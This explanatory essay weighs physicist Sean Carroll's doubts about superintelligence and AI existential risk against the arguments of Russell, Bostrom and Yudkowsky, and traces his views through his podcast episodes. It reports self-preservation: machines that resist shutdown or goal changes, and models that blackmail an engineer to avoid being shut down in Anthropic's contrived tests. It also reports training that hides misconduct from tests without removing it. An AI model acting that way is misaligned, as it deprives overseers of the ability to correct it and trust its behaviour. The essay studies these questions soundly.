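# Sean Carroll's doubts about superintelligence and existential risk from AI

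## Carroll's starting point and the arguments he doubts

Sean Carroll is an American theoretical physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University. He has written popular books on cosmology and quantum mechanics, and since 2018 he has hosted Mindscape, a podcast where he interviews researchers from many fields. Artificial intelligence (AI) is not his specialty, but he returns to it often, and he doubts that it will escape human control and destroy humanity. His doubts are interesting partly because he thinks a machine could really think, while some other people dismiss the danger because they believe one never could.

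Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with the breadth of human abilities, though Carroll takes it to mean a machine with human-like tendencies as well as capacities. In a takeover, AI systems hold decisive control and nobody can remove them from it. Carroll uses "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The current argument centres on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers train first to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out tasks.

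### Possible in principle

In November 2023, Carroll (2023) devoted a solo episode of his podcast Mindscape to AI. A listener had asked him why experts differ so radically about the risks. Carroll began from physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, so he saw nothing in consciousness or human reasoning that a computer could not in principle duplicate. But he called the claim that AGI was close "extremely wrong". His doubts were about the systems of the day and the pace of progress, and he left open what machines might eventually become.

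Carroll acknowledged that he had never written a language model and did only trivial programming. He said that people should have opinions outside their own field, as long as they hold them no more firmly than their knowledge allows, and that he would change his mind if his critics agreed on why he was wrong. He had thought of writing an academic paper on the subject but decided that he did not know the earlier work well enough. He applied the same standard to computer scientists. He thought many of them knew a great deal about computers but much less about what intelligence, value and morality are.

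### A capable machine with the wrong objective

Stuart Russell's argument assumes the least of the well-known arguments for alarm. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made it at length in *Human Compatible* (2019). It has roughly four premises.

1. Engineers build AI on a "standard model": people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine finds ways to achieve it.
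2. People can seldom state completely and correctly what they want.
3. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective will sacrifice things the objective leaves out, and a more capable machine will do so more thoroughly.
4. Almost any objective gives the machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

None of this requires the machine to be conscious or malicious, or to surpass people at everything. In a passage that a review in AI and Faith quotes, Russell concedes that the standard model is safe if the objective is sure to be right or if people can easily reset the machine. He expects both conditions to fail as AI grows more powerful.

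In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (27 April 2020), Carroll asked Russell whether AI was likely to become much smarter than people, and whether anyone should worry if it did. Russell said that perhaps half a dozen major breakthroughs were still needed and that he expected seriously risky systems towards the end of the century. He thought it reasonable to worry already, as one would about an asteroid due in 60 or 70 years.

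Carroll pressed Russell on where a superintelligence would physically exist and how it would act on the world. Russell thought it would probably draw on computers across the cloud, and pointed out that words alone can move people to do a great deal. He then offered the fossil fuel industry as an existing example of the failure he had in mind, describing it as an algorithm that maximises profit, does great damage as a side effect, and resists attempts to stop it. Carroll would not accept this as a case of superintelligence. He said the industry lacks self-awareness, and that people who use the word imagine something more human-like, which knows what it is doing and wants to do it.

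Carroll was right that the example is weak evidence about a machine able to outwit everyone, since people run the industry and other people can regulate it. Bostrom would also exclude it, because he argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that corporations are not superintelligences. He considered them too loosely integrated to count as intellects and noted that they do worse than single humans at many things. But Russell's argument does not assume self-awareness. It requires only a system that is very good at reaching an objective, and the damage would be the same whether or not that system resembles a person on the inside.

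Carroll also conceded a major point to Russell, saying he was "completely on your side" in seeing no natural tendency for AI to benefit humans, but he wanted a vivid account of the harm. Russell described a machine whose task is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and which gets rid of the people who produce the gas. If it is forbidden to kill anyone, it spends decades persuading people that having children is immoral. Russell argued that people would respond to any scenario he described by adding a rule against it, and the machine would find another way to reach its goal. This is a fair reply, though it gives a sceptic little to test.

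Russell's remedy is to avoid giving the machine a fixed objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes, as the book does, a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from how people behave. An example shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 units to its owner and a 20 percent chance of leaving the owner 20 units worse off. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine asks first, and the owner vetoes the plan in the bad case, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine therefore does better by asking and, for the same reason, by letting the owner switch it off. A machine already certain that the plan was good would gain nothing from asking or from allowing itself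 to be switched off.

Carroll liked the idea but questioned its weak points. He asked whether Russell had built such systems, and Russell said he had done so only in tiny simulated worlds, where they did defer and ask permission. Carroll then asked whether the machine would become more certain with age, and harder to correct. In a sense it would, Russell said, but it would be certain only when it was right, provided that its starting assumptions allowed for every possible pattern of human preference, which he called a tall order. Carroll asked what a preference is, given that people's wishes conflict and change, and Russell agreed that the gap between idealised and actual people was probably the hardest conceptual part of his programme. Carroll also asked whether a superintelligent machine might edit its own motives. Russell hoped to prove mathematically that the software could never overwrite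 its core, but proving that it could never persuade a human to do so would be much harder. Carroll closed by saying that Russell had given good reasons for everyone to think hard about the problem.

### Any goal, the same intermediate aims

Bostrom had already given a general answer to the question about editing motives. An agent that wants X will usually see that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, so it has a reason to leave its goals alone. This argument is part of a larger case. Bostrom presented its main theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and expanded the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The premises of the case are as follows.

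1. Intelligence, in the relevant sense, is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims: to stay in operation, to keep its goals, to think better, and to gain technology and resources. This is instrumental convergence.
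4. An AI of roughly human level could improve its own hardware and code, and the improved version could do the same again. Superintelligence might then follow within days. The usual name for this is an intelligence explosion.
5. The first superintelligence might have no rival able to oppose it.

If all five hold, a superintelligence whose final goal leaves out human welfare would often have reason to take the resources people need to survive and to remove people as a possible threat.

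Bostrom has several replies to the natural objection to orthogonality, which is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and act on it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, then learning moral facts would not change what the machine pursues. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough standing desire could override the moral belief. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean something less than full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner.

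The thesis is weaker than it can sound, because it concerns which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) likewise notes that Bostrom supposes only that someone *could* program a superintelligence with stable and overwhelming final goals. Instrumental convergence is also limited, because an agent among rivals of similar power may not benefit from grabbing more resources. Bostrom admits that strategy among several superintelligences is poorly understood. The alarming conclusion therefore depends heavily on the sudden explosion and the absence of rivals, the two premises for which a sceptic can most reasonably ask for evidence.

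Bostrom's best-known example, from a 2003 paper, is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips because a well-meaning team made a mistake in designing its goal system. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal. Bostrom chose paperclips as an arbitrary goal to show that great intelligence need not come with sensible aims, not to forecast an industrial accident. He notes that even a modest target would not make the machine safe, since an agent told to make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count.

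In Carroll's 2023 retelling of the story, a machine with a factory and some robots took an instruction too literally. He objected that an instruction is not a value. Bostrom could accept this and keep his argument, because he also warns against attributing human drives to machines. He even avoids calling the convergent aims "drives", noting that people with all sorts of goals have reason to fill out a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it.

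### Unintended goals and no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a much stronger conclusion, which requires more premises. He and Nate Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has worked on controlling superintelligence for two decades. The fullest short version of their case is *The Problem*, which MIRI put on its website in February 2025.

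1. AI will not stop at human level, and AI that improves AI will carry it far beyond.
2. Solving long, hard problems in a surprising world takes persistent pursuit of an outcome, so a superintelligence will behave as if it had goals, whatever it feels or does not feel.
3. Engineers grow AI systems by training them. Training rewards outward behaviour and does not reliably put the intended goal inside.
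4. Nobody can fully test a method of control until a system exists that could really take over, and if the method fails then, there is no second try.
5. A superintelligence with unintended goals would have both a reason to displace humanity and the means.

The third premise separates Yudkowsky from Russell. In Russell's carbon dioxide story, the machine does exactly what someone asked. Specialists call choosing the right goal outer alignment, and getting any chosen goal into the system inner alignment. MIRI regards inner alignment as more fundamental because it thinks developers are nowhere near being able to get a machine to carry out a wish, even badly. The main support for this view is an analogy with natural selection, which "trained" humans only to pass on their genes but produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food, a taste that served the purpose until people invented junk food.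 The analogy shows that training for a simple target can produce something else, but not how often this will happen with methods that engineers can change. MIRI itself concedes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection.

To support the fourth premise, Yudkowsky noted in a Time article, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that AI took more than 60 years to reach its present abilities. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. People in other fields learn from failed attempts, but he argued that nobody would survive a failed first attempt at superhuman AI to learn from it.

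The latest full statement of the argument is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Lawfare quotes the book's central claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods or understanding like today's, every person on Earth will die. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively.

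That figure requires each premise to be very likely. If there were five independent premises, each 90 percent likely, all of them would hold only about 59 percent of the time. For all five to hold 90 percent of the time, each would have to be about 98 percent likely. MIRI would answer that the premises support one another and that many different routes lead to the same outcome, because most goals a superintelligence might have leave no room for people. Even someone who doubts one premise and puts the danger at 10 or 20 percent can still think it among the most serious in the world, so refuting Yudkowsky's certainty does not refute Russell's worry.

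These writers also disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. Russell told Carroll that keeping control of AI was feasible, given a great deal of hard engineering. In 2003, Bostrom thought the safest course was to build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could protect humanity from other dangers.

### The version Carroll rejected

Carroll dismissed the extinction argument near the end of the 2023 episode without naming any of the three. He had said he would not dwell on the subject. As he described it, the argument is first that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves serious attention, and second that AI will soon have "God-like intelligence", so people will be unable to outsmart it and it will do whatever it wants. He appreciated the first point but called the second "kind of nonsense".

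Carroll's sketch of the argument keeps the premise about power but drops most of the others. It gives no reason why the machine would have harmful goals, which orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the failure of training are meant to explain. The tiny-chance argument also doesn't fit everyone on the other side. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that even a small probability of superintelligence arriving soon would justify serious thought, but people who put the chance of extinction above 90 percent don't need that argument.

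Carroll replied that AI might also save humanity from nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, so an imaginable catastrophe does not make AI bad on balance. Bostrom had made much the same point in arguing for building superintelligence carefully. The point counts against giving up AI, but much less against Russell's demand that engineers learn to control it first. Carroll did not rely much on this reply. He said his "real argument" was with the picture of a God-like intelligence, and it depended on his view that people go wrong as soon as they describe language models in terms of intelligence, values and goals.

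## November 2023: language models without goals or values

Most of Carroll's solo episode "AI Thinks Different" concerned language models as they stood in late 2023. He argued that they do not model the world as people do and that they have no feelings or goals. His claim about world models has held up least well, partly by his own account, but his doubts about extinction depend more on his claims about feelings and values.

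### Does a language model have a model of the world?

Carroll used "world model" to mean something inside the program that corresponds to physical reality, such as a representation of the fact that space has three dimensions. Engineers had not put one in, but had trained the networks to produce plausible text. This approach had soundly beaten symbolic AI, an older approach that tried to represent the world explicitly. A network might still have built a world model on its own, if having one is the best way to predict text. Carroll said this would be amazingly important, but he saw no evidence that it had happened. He said human-sounding answers could not count as evidence, because the networks are trained to produce them.

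Carroll looked for questions where familiar patterns of words lead to the wrong answer. He asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up, with bare hands, a cast iron skillet he had used the day before to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. It warned him of severe burns. He asked GPT-4, the more capable model at the time, about multiplying two integers. It told him that the result is very unlikely to be prime and that the chance shrinks as the numbers grow. The product of two integers greater than one is never prime.

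Carroll's favourite test was chess on a torus, where the left edge of the board joins the right edge and the top joins the bottom, so a piece leaving one side comes back on the opposite side. He asked GPT-4 whether White or Black would generally win. In the usual starting position, White's main pieces fill the bottom row and Black's fill the top row. On the joined board these rows are neighbours with no pawns between them, and the two kings stand on adjacent squares. Carroll's answer was that White wins by taking the black king on the first move.

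GPT-4's reply described the variant as a fascinating twist on the classic game. It discussed first-move advantage, middle-game strategy, unpredictability and the lack of data on such games, and concluded that White might keep some advantage but that much would depend on how well the players adapted. Carroll called this "highly sophisticated nonsense". The reply would have suited almost any question about a new chess variant and showed no sign that GPT-4 had worked out where the pieces stood.

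Two listeners then disputed Carroll's own solution in the comments under the episode. One pointed out that White starts in check from three black pieces. (The black queen, a bishop and a knight attack the white king across the join.) White cannot escape, because the king's only captures would leave it next to the black king, so White is checkmated and Black wins. The other listener noted that both kings start in check, which the rules never allow, so no legal game is possible.

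The listeners have the stronger case under the ordinary rules, because a player may not ignore a check even to attack the other king. GPT-4's answer is wrong on any of these readings, but Carroll's slip weakens the inference he drew from the test. He has a mental model of a chessboard, yet he overlooked the attack on White's king. A wrong answer can come from having no model or from using one carelessly, and a single question is not enough to show which.

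Later systems failed in similar ways. In August 2025 Mind Matters (2025), an openly sceptical site, published a conversation in which GPT-5 offered to draw rotated tic-tac-toe boards to show how rotation "messes with recognition", although a rotated grid is the same grid. *Chatbot still can't handle tic tac toe* (2025) compared GPT-5 to a student trained to write generic essays, much as Carroll had compared language models in 2023. One commenter there blamed weak spatial reasoning. In December 2025 Epoch AI (2025), which tests AI systems, reported that no frontier model had reached 40 percent on its chess puzzles. That figure is a year old, and many people who can picture a chessboard well would also fail hard puzzles.

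Looking inside the networks gives better evidence. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers train a simple classifier to detect a feature in a network's internal activity, then alter that feature and check whether the output changes as predicted. In August 2026 Carroll interviewed Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, who described several results. In one, Anthropic found that one of its Claude models, given a line of verse ending in "grab it", chose "rabbit" as the rhyme before it wrote the words leading up to it.

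Sripada's own laboratory studied Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict text. The researchers told the model that a crayon was red and asked for its colour, but added a rule to swap red and blue. They found one set of pathways producing the automatic answer and another applying the rule. When they made the rule very long, the model applied it less well, as a person would. Sripada thinks prediction alone can produce these mechanisms, because there are far too many possible questions and answers to memorise, so a network has to find regularities.

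These results concern planning and rule-following more than knowledge of skillets and tables. But they undercut Carroll's main argument for doubt in 2023, that there was no reason for a network trained on text to develop anything of the kind. In *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, Carroll (2026) said the case had shifted his credences. He now found it persuasive that language models had, in important ways, rediscovered how people think.

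Carroll still had counterexamples. He said that a model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 500 feet away to get the car washed will recommend walking. Sripada admitted that he had been about to say the same. Sripada also acknowledged that he was presenting one side of the debate. He said that a model needs at least 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to become fluent, while a child may need 100 million, and he called this an embarrassment for his view. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, still argued in a Quanta Magazine podcast that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. Specialists have not settled the matter, but Carroll no longer holds to his flat denial of 2023.

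### From feelings to values

Carroll's argument about feelings starts from the physics of living things. An organism is out of equilibrium with its surroundings and survives only by keeping its internal state within certain limits, which is called homeostasis. Natural selection favoured creatures that did this well. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, Carroll treats feelings as part of this process. A creature feels hungry or cold when its internal state drifts, and the feeling pushes it to correct the problem. Carroll thinks boredom and anxiety work in a similar way. On this account, goals grow out of such feelings, and values grow out of people's goals and preferences. A language model has no internal state that it must maintain to survive, so Carroll thinks it lacks the foundation for goals and values.

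Carroll said that his students would become annoyed or worried if he stood in front of them and said nothing. ChatGPT does not mind if he opens it and types nothing, and he can resume the conversation a day later as if no time had passed. A programmer could make it complain after a few minutes, but Carroll would consider that fake annoyance, because nothing inside the system would need correcting. He saw no obstacle in principle to creating real annoyance. Engineers could put AIs in bodies, make them compete, let the failures die and let the others pass on their traits, but they were not doing so.

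The step from feelings to values relies on moral constructivism, the view that people construct moral truths rather than discover them, though not arbitrarily. On this view, people have reasons for constructing morality as they do because they are biological creatures who already have feelings and preferences. Moral philosophy makes those inclinations more systematic and rational. Carroll held that a language model has no moral inclinations to systematise. Telling a machine to make paperclips therefore gives it an order but not a value, since, as he put it, "Values are not instructions you can't help but follow."

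Constructivism alone does not establish Carroll's conclusion. It requires beings that start with some inclinations and can reflect on them, but those inclinations need not come from natural selection or help keep a body alive. Carroll also assumes that only something like a self-maintaining organism has the right kind of inclinations. His conclusion rests mostly on this assumption, which he supported mainly by describing how humans came to have values.

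His complaint about borrowed words is easier to accept. Physicists gave "entanglement" a precise meaning in quantum mechanics, and Carroll has spent years explaining that no string connects the two particles. "Value" causes similar trouble when people apply it to a machine and assume that everything else about human values comes with it. Science fiction has added to the confusion. Characters such as Data in *Star Trek* have taught audiences to expect a being without emotions to sound flat, so a warm and funny machine seems to have emotions. But engineers trained language models to sound human, so we would expect the models to sound warm whether or not they feel anything.

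Carroll advised people who want to stop AI from doing harm to call their work "AI safety" instead of "value alignment". He did not object to the work itself. The new name would avoid a misleading word, but it is less specific, because safety includes locks, monitoring and off switches as well as the system's own tendencies. People who try to shape those tendencies still need a name for them.

Carroll returned to feelings twice in 2026, in the monthly "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) episodes for his supporters. In June, on Mindscape (2026), a listener asked whether boredom was only an outward sign of consciousness or pointed to something deeper, such as needs that can go unsatisfied over time. Carroll said he was no expert and had only "vague feelings" about consciousness, beyond a firm belief that it requires no change to the laws of physics. He thought it plausible that boredom and tiredness come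 from body and mind drifting out of their preferred states. He suggested that consciousness might have evolved as part of the process that pulls them back, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. He first called this connection probable, then withdrew the word.

The May question was a harder test. It concerned Anthropic's discovery of patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to emotions such as happiness or fear and promote the behaviour that goes with them. On Mindscape (2026), Carroll called the result intriguing but "completely expected", since people had trained the model on human ways of talking. As an easy check, he suggested telling a model that is acting happy to act sad. He said it would do so, whereas real people cannot change their moods on request.

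This is a reasonable but not decisive reason to doubt that the model feels happy, since people can also act sad when they are not. It matters much less for safety. Carroll did not dispute that the patterns exist or that they help predict what the model does. If a short prompt can replace one disposition with another, people who rely on the model have an extra reason to worry about how it will behave.

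### Steering without wanting

The 2023 episode got a friendly reception from Decoding the Gurus, a podcast in which a psychologist and an anthropologist examine public intellectuals, often unkindly. In *Sean Carroll* (2024), the hosts asked whether he had strayed too far from his field, and according to a comment on Carroll's website, they found almost nothing wrong. Some of his own listeners were less satisfied. One argued that evolution had an objective and produced creatures with goals, so training could do the same. For example, a model might acquire the goal of sounding smart because people reward answers that sound smart. The listener agreed that such goals would differ from human ones, and thought this was the whole reason to talk about alignment.

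Bostrom and Russell could give the same reply in a more general form. A system is dangerous if its actions reliably lead towards some outcome, it adjusts when something gets in the way, and the outcome is bad for people, even if the system feels nothing about that outcome. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program Carroll mentioned in the episode, doesn't want to win, but it finds moves that lead towards a win whatever its opponent does. Carroll's comparison with a thermostat also supports this reply, since a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature without feeling cold.

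Carroll's argument removes one reason for fear, the assumption that a clever machine will crave power or resent its makers as an ambitious person might. Those feelings have a biological history that the machine lacks. But Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence doesn't rely on them, so he can agree with Carroll on this point without weakening his case.

Evidence that language models do not pursue outcomes persistently would be a better answer to him. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, which replied and then stopped, but it fits later systems less well. As Sripada told Carroll, models now break a problem into subtasks and hand some of them to other agents. A chatbot does nothing between prompts because a company set up the product that way, and a user can give the same model a long task and leave it running.

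The two sides also judge AI by different standards. Carroll said that nobody could claim to have built a truly general intelligence unless it had the self-regulation that drives living things. Since he defines AGI as human-like in tendencies as well as capacities, this is close to true by definition. Bostrom defines superintelligence by ability alone, so a system could fall well short of AGI in Carroll's sense and still have the abilities that Bostrom considers dangerous.

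Carroll is right that today's language models lack the bodily needs behind human feelings, that their talk of emotion is poor evidence that they have any, and that an instruction is not the same as a value. These points do not show that a capable system will be safe. He partly conceded this when he said the paperclip story might or might not be a worry. But at the end of the episode he used the same points to argue against the fear of extinction, and they cannot support that conclusion without evidence about how the systems behave.

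### Whether good conduct carries over

One way to ask whether a machine has something like values, without first deciding whether it has feelings, is to check whether the conduct engineers train into it carries over to circumstances unlike the training. A person who values honesty will usually be honest even in situations their teachers never mentioned, while an instruction may cover only the cases it lists.

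In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic. Their main test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Averaged over three such tests, misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used examples where the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

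They then tried quite different material, conversations in which the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This dataset was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like examples, but it did as well on the original tests, reducing misconduct to around zero, and better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Another experiment combined stories of AIs behaving well with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the material did not target the test scenarios.

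That is much more like teaching a value than giving an order. Other results from Kutasov and colleagues are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on the character it was playing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. The scenarios are also artificial. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have vivid results to show policymakers. The percentages show how training changes a model's responses to a contrived test, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

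Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the tests lowered misconduct on those tests but not on separate audits, so it made bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Carroll could fairly say that a disposition that disappears in an unfamiliar setting is not much of a value. Russell would find this alarming, because a model can pass every test its makers think of and still behave badly in a situation they did not foresee.

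## June 2026: intelligence is not a single quantity

The harm a model could do in a situation nobody foresaw depends partly on its capabilities. Carroll discussed AI capabilities in the June 2026 AMA, when two listeners asked whether recent progress had changed his mind. One asked about existential risk and mentioned AI agents that coordinate complex tasks and even hire people online. The other asked about physics, because OpenAI had just used a language model to disprove a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

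Carroll replied that many people make a huge mistake by treating intelligence as one-dimensional. He had recently talked about this with Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, and both were frustrated by how hard the point is to get across. He pictured intelligence as a high-dimensional, "spiky" space of the problems a mind can solve and the methods it can use. Language models do impressive things by methods unlike ours, so he expects them to be very good at some tasks, matching people with PhDs, and much worse at others.

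Carroll admitted that language models had improved far more over ten years than he had expected. But given how good they had become, it did not surprise him that they could prove or disprove a well-formed conjecture. He grouped this with chess, Go and protein folding, which are all clearly stated problems with more possibilities than a person can search. For his own research questions, though, he used AI as a "hypercharged version of Wikipedia", excellent when the answer or something close to it already existed. When he tried to change how people think about a problem, as he often does in his work, it did poorly.

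Carroll said he still hadn't heard what the extinction risk was. He said one kind of scenario rests only on the idea that AI will be so intelligent that it outwits us, and he called that a "very shallow analysis".

### What the argument rules out

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, made this argument before Carroll. He wrote in the magazine in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that, by the same reasoning, "smarter than gorillas" would mean nothing and gorillas would have nothing to fear from humans. Chimpanzees may even beat people at some tests of short-term memory, but this has done little to protect them from us.

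Suppose there are only three abilities, and a human expert scores 5 on each while an AI scores 9, 2 and 5. If all three abilities count equally, the AI wins by 16 points to 15. If the second ability counts double, the expert wins by 20 to 18. Neither is simply smarter, because the ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose, as Carroll correctly argues.

An AI with the profile (12, 6, 7) beats the expert at all three abilities, so it scores higher under any positive weights. Its abilities are still uneven, and intelligence still has three dimensions. An AI with the profile (30, 1, 30) is hopeless at the second ability, so it is not better at everything, but people would lose to it in any contest that depended only on the other two. Carroll's argument therefore rules out a single scale for mice, people and AIs, but not a system that is better than people at everything, or at the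 few things that confer power.

The more abilities intelligence includes, the harder it is to surpass people at all of them. Suppose there are 20 abilities and an AI has a 90 percent chance of surpassing people at each. If the chances are independent, its chance of surpassing people at all 20 is about 12 percent (0.9^20). If it always surpasses people at either all of them or none, the chance is 90 percent. Carroll's picture is therefore most reassuring if progress in one ability is a poor predictor of progress in the others.

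### Rival definitions

Carroll had already complained in 2023 that "intelligence" is a word borrowed from people. The writers he disagrees with define it in ways that depend less on a single scale than he suggests. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group across many general fields.
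- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better.

Carroll's argument is weakest when applied to speed. A mind with exactly the human profile, running 10,000 times faster, would get through a year of thinking in less than an hour. Its advantage would be clear without weighing one ability against another. AI already shows something like this advantage in narrow tasks. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to recreate the core of a physicist's doctoral thesis, which had taken its author a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that he keeps AI agents running around the clock.

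The argument is stronger against Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence, because "vastly better" thinking suggests that thinking improves in one direction. Bostrom explains the idea mostly by comparing people with other animals. The comparison works because humans can do many useful things that animals can't do at all, but it gives no way to measure improvement beyond human intelligence.

Yudkowsky does offer a measure of intelligence, which he defined in essays from 2008 as efficient optimisation across domains. Optimisation means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes would be as good as the one a system reaches, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. "Efficient" means relative to the time and computing power the system uses, and "across domains" excludes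 a program that can only play chess.

This gives a number for one task, but combining numbers from several tasks again requires choosing weights. Carroll could fairly say that Yudkowsky has not produced a single quantity either. Yudkowsky's argument for danger doesn't need one, though, because it depends on the machine being better than people at steering in the domains that would decide a conflict between them.

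### Whether abilities rise together

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They describe this pattern with a common factor, a single number for each person that accounts for part of every score. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, which covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The scores were correlated strongly enough to support a common factor, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

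That counts against the idea that each ability improves on its own, at least for tests taken in text. But a common factor among models is compatible with spiky profiles. Suppose an older model scores (4, 1, 3) and a newer one scores (8, 2, 6). Every score has doubled, yet the expert with (5, 5, 5) still beats the newer model on the second ability. After two more doublings, the profile would be (32, 8, 24), as uneven as before but ahead of the expert on every ability. The common factor shows that improvement is broad, but not how far behind the weakest ability started or whether it will keep up.

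There is also some doubt about what the tests measure. On Quanta Magazine's podcast, Melanie Mitchell described an AI system that seemed good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers. As a control, researchers asked the same questions without showing the diagrams, and the system could still answer them because something in the wording gave the answers away. If several tests have this flaw, something other than reasoning may make their scores rise together. Mitchell wants researchers to vary the test items, run more controls and study the failures, and she thinks computer scientists seldom learn to do this.

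Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, built a test that avoids the most obvious leak. According to Kagan-Kans, Raju and his colleagues collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. In September 2026 the leading models could solve about 60 percent. Soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored nearly 90 percent. When the researchers gave it the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in some of them, including one Karch had written. With those errors corrected, it had solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than three dollars per correct answer.

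These are all calculations with definite answers, so they are little evidence of whether the same model has good judgement or understands people. But they do weaken Carroll's comparison with chess and Go, because the programs that mastered those games could do nothing else. In 2021 Mitchell made a similar point about a system that had learned an Atari game but had to relearn it if somebody moved the paddle a few pixels. When Steven Strogatz, the podcast's host, reminded her of this, she replied that it was hard to know what transfer between fields means for models trained on nearly everything. The same model can now work on both physics and number theory, so excellence in one narrow field is no longer a sign that a system is narrow.

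### Well-formed problems and new ways of thinking

Carroll's distinction between solving a stated problem and changing how people think about it was severely tested in the second half of 2026. The conjecture his listener mentioned was probably Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points, out of a given number on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. According to the mathematician Strogatz, the AI solved it by joining two parts of mathematics in a way people had not really tried. He said mathematicians would consider this an aesthetic high point if a person had done it.

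Mitchell agreed that bringing together two unexpected things that work was creative. But it reminded her of EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined hundreds of mathematical ideas. Most of its output was junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting results. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried and how it recognised the right one.

The case exposes a gap in Carroll's distinction. A question can be well-formed and still need a new way of thinking to answer it. Carroll's own view allows for this, since it treats problems and methods as separate.

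The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is about as well-formed as a question can be. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it to newcomers as a claim about how many prime numbers there are up to some number n. Suppose each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes differs from the number expected under this assumption by at most roughly the square root of n. There are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the difference between the actual and expected counts to around a million.

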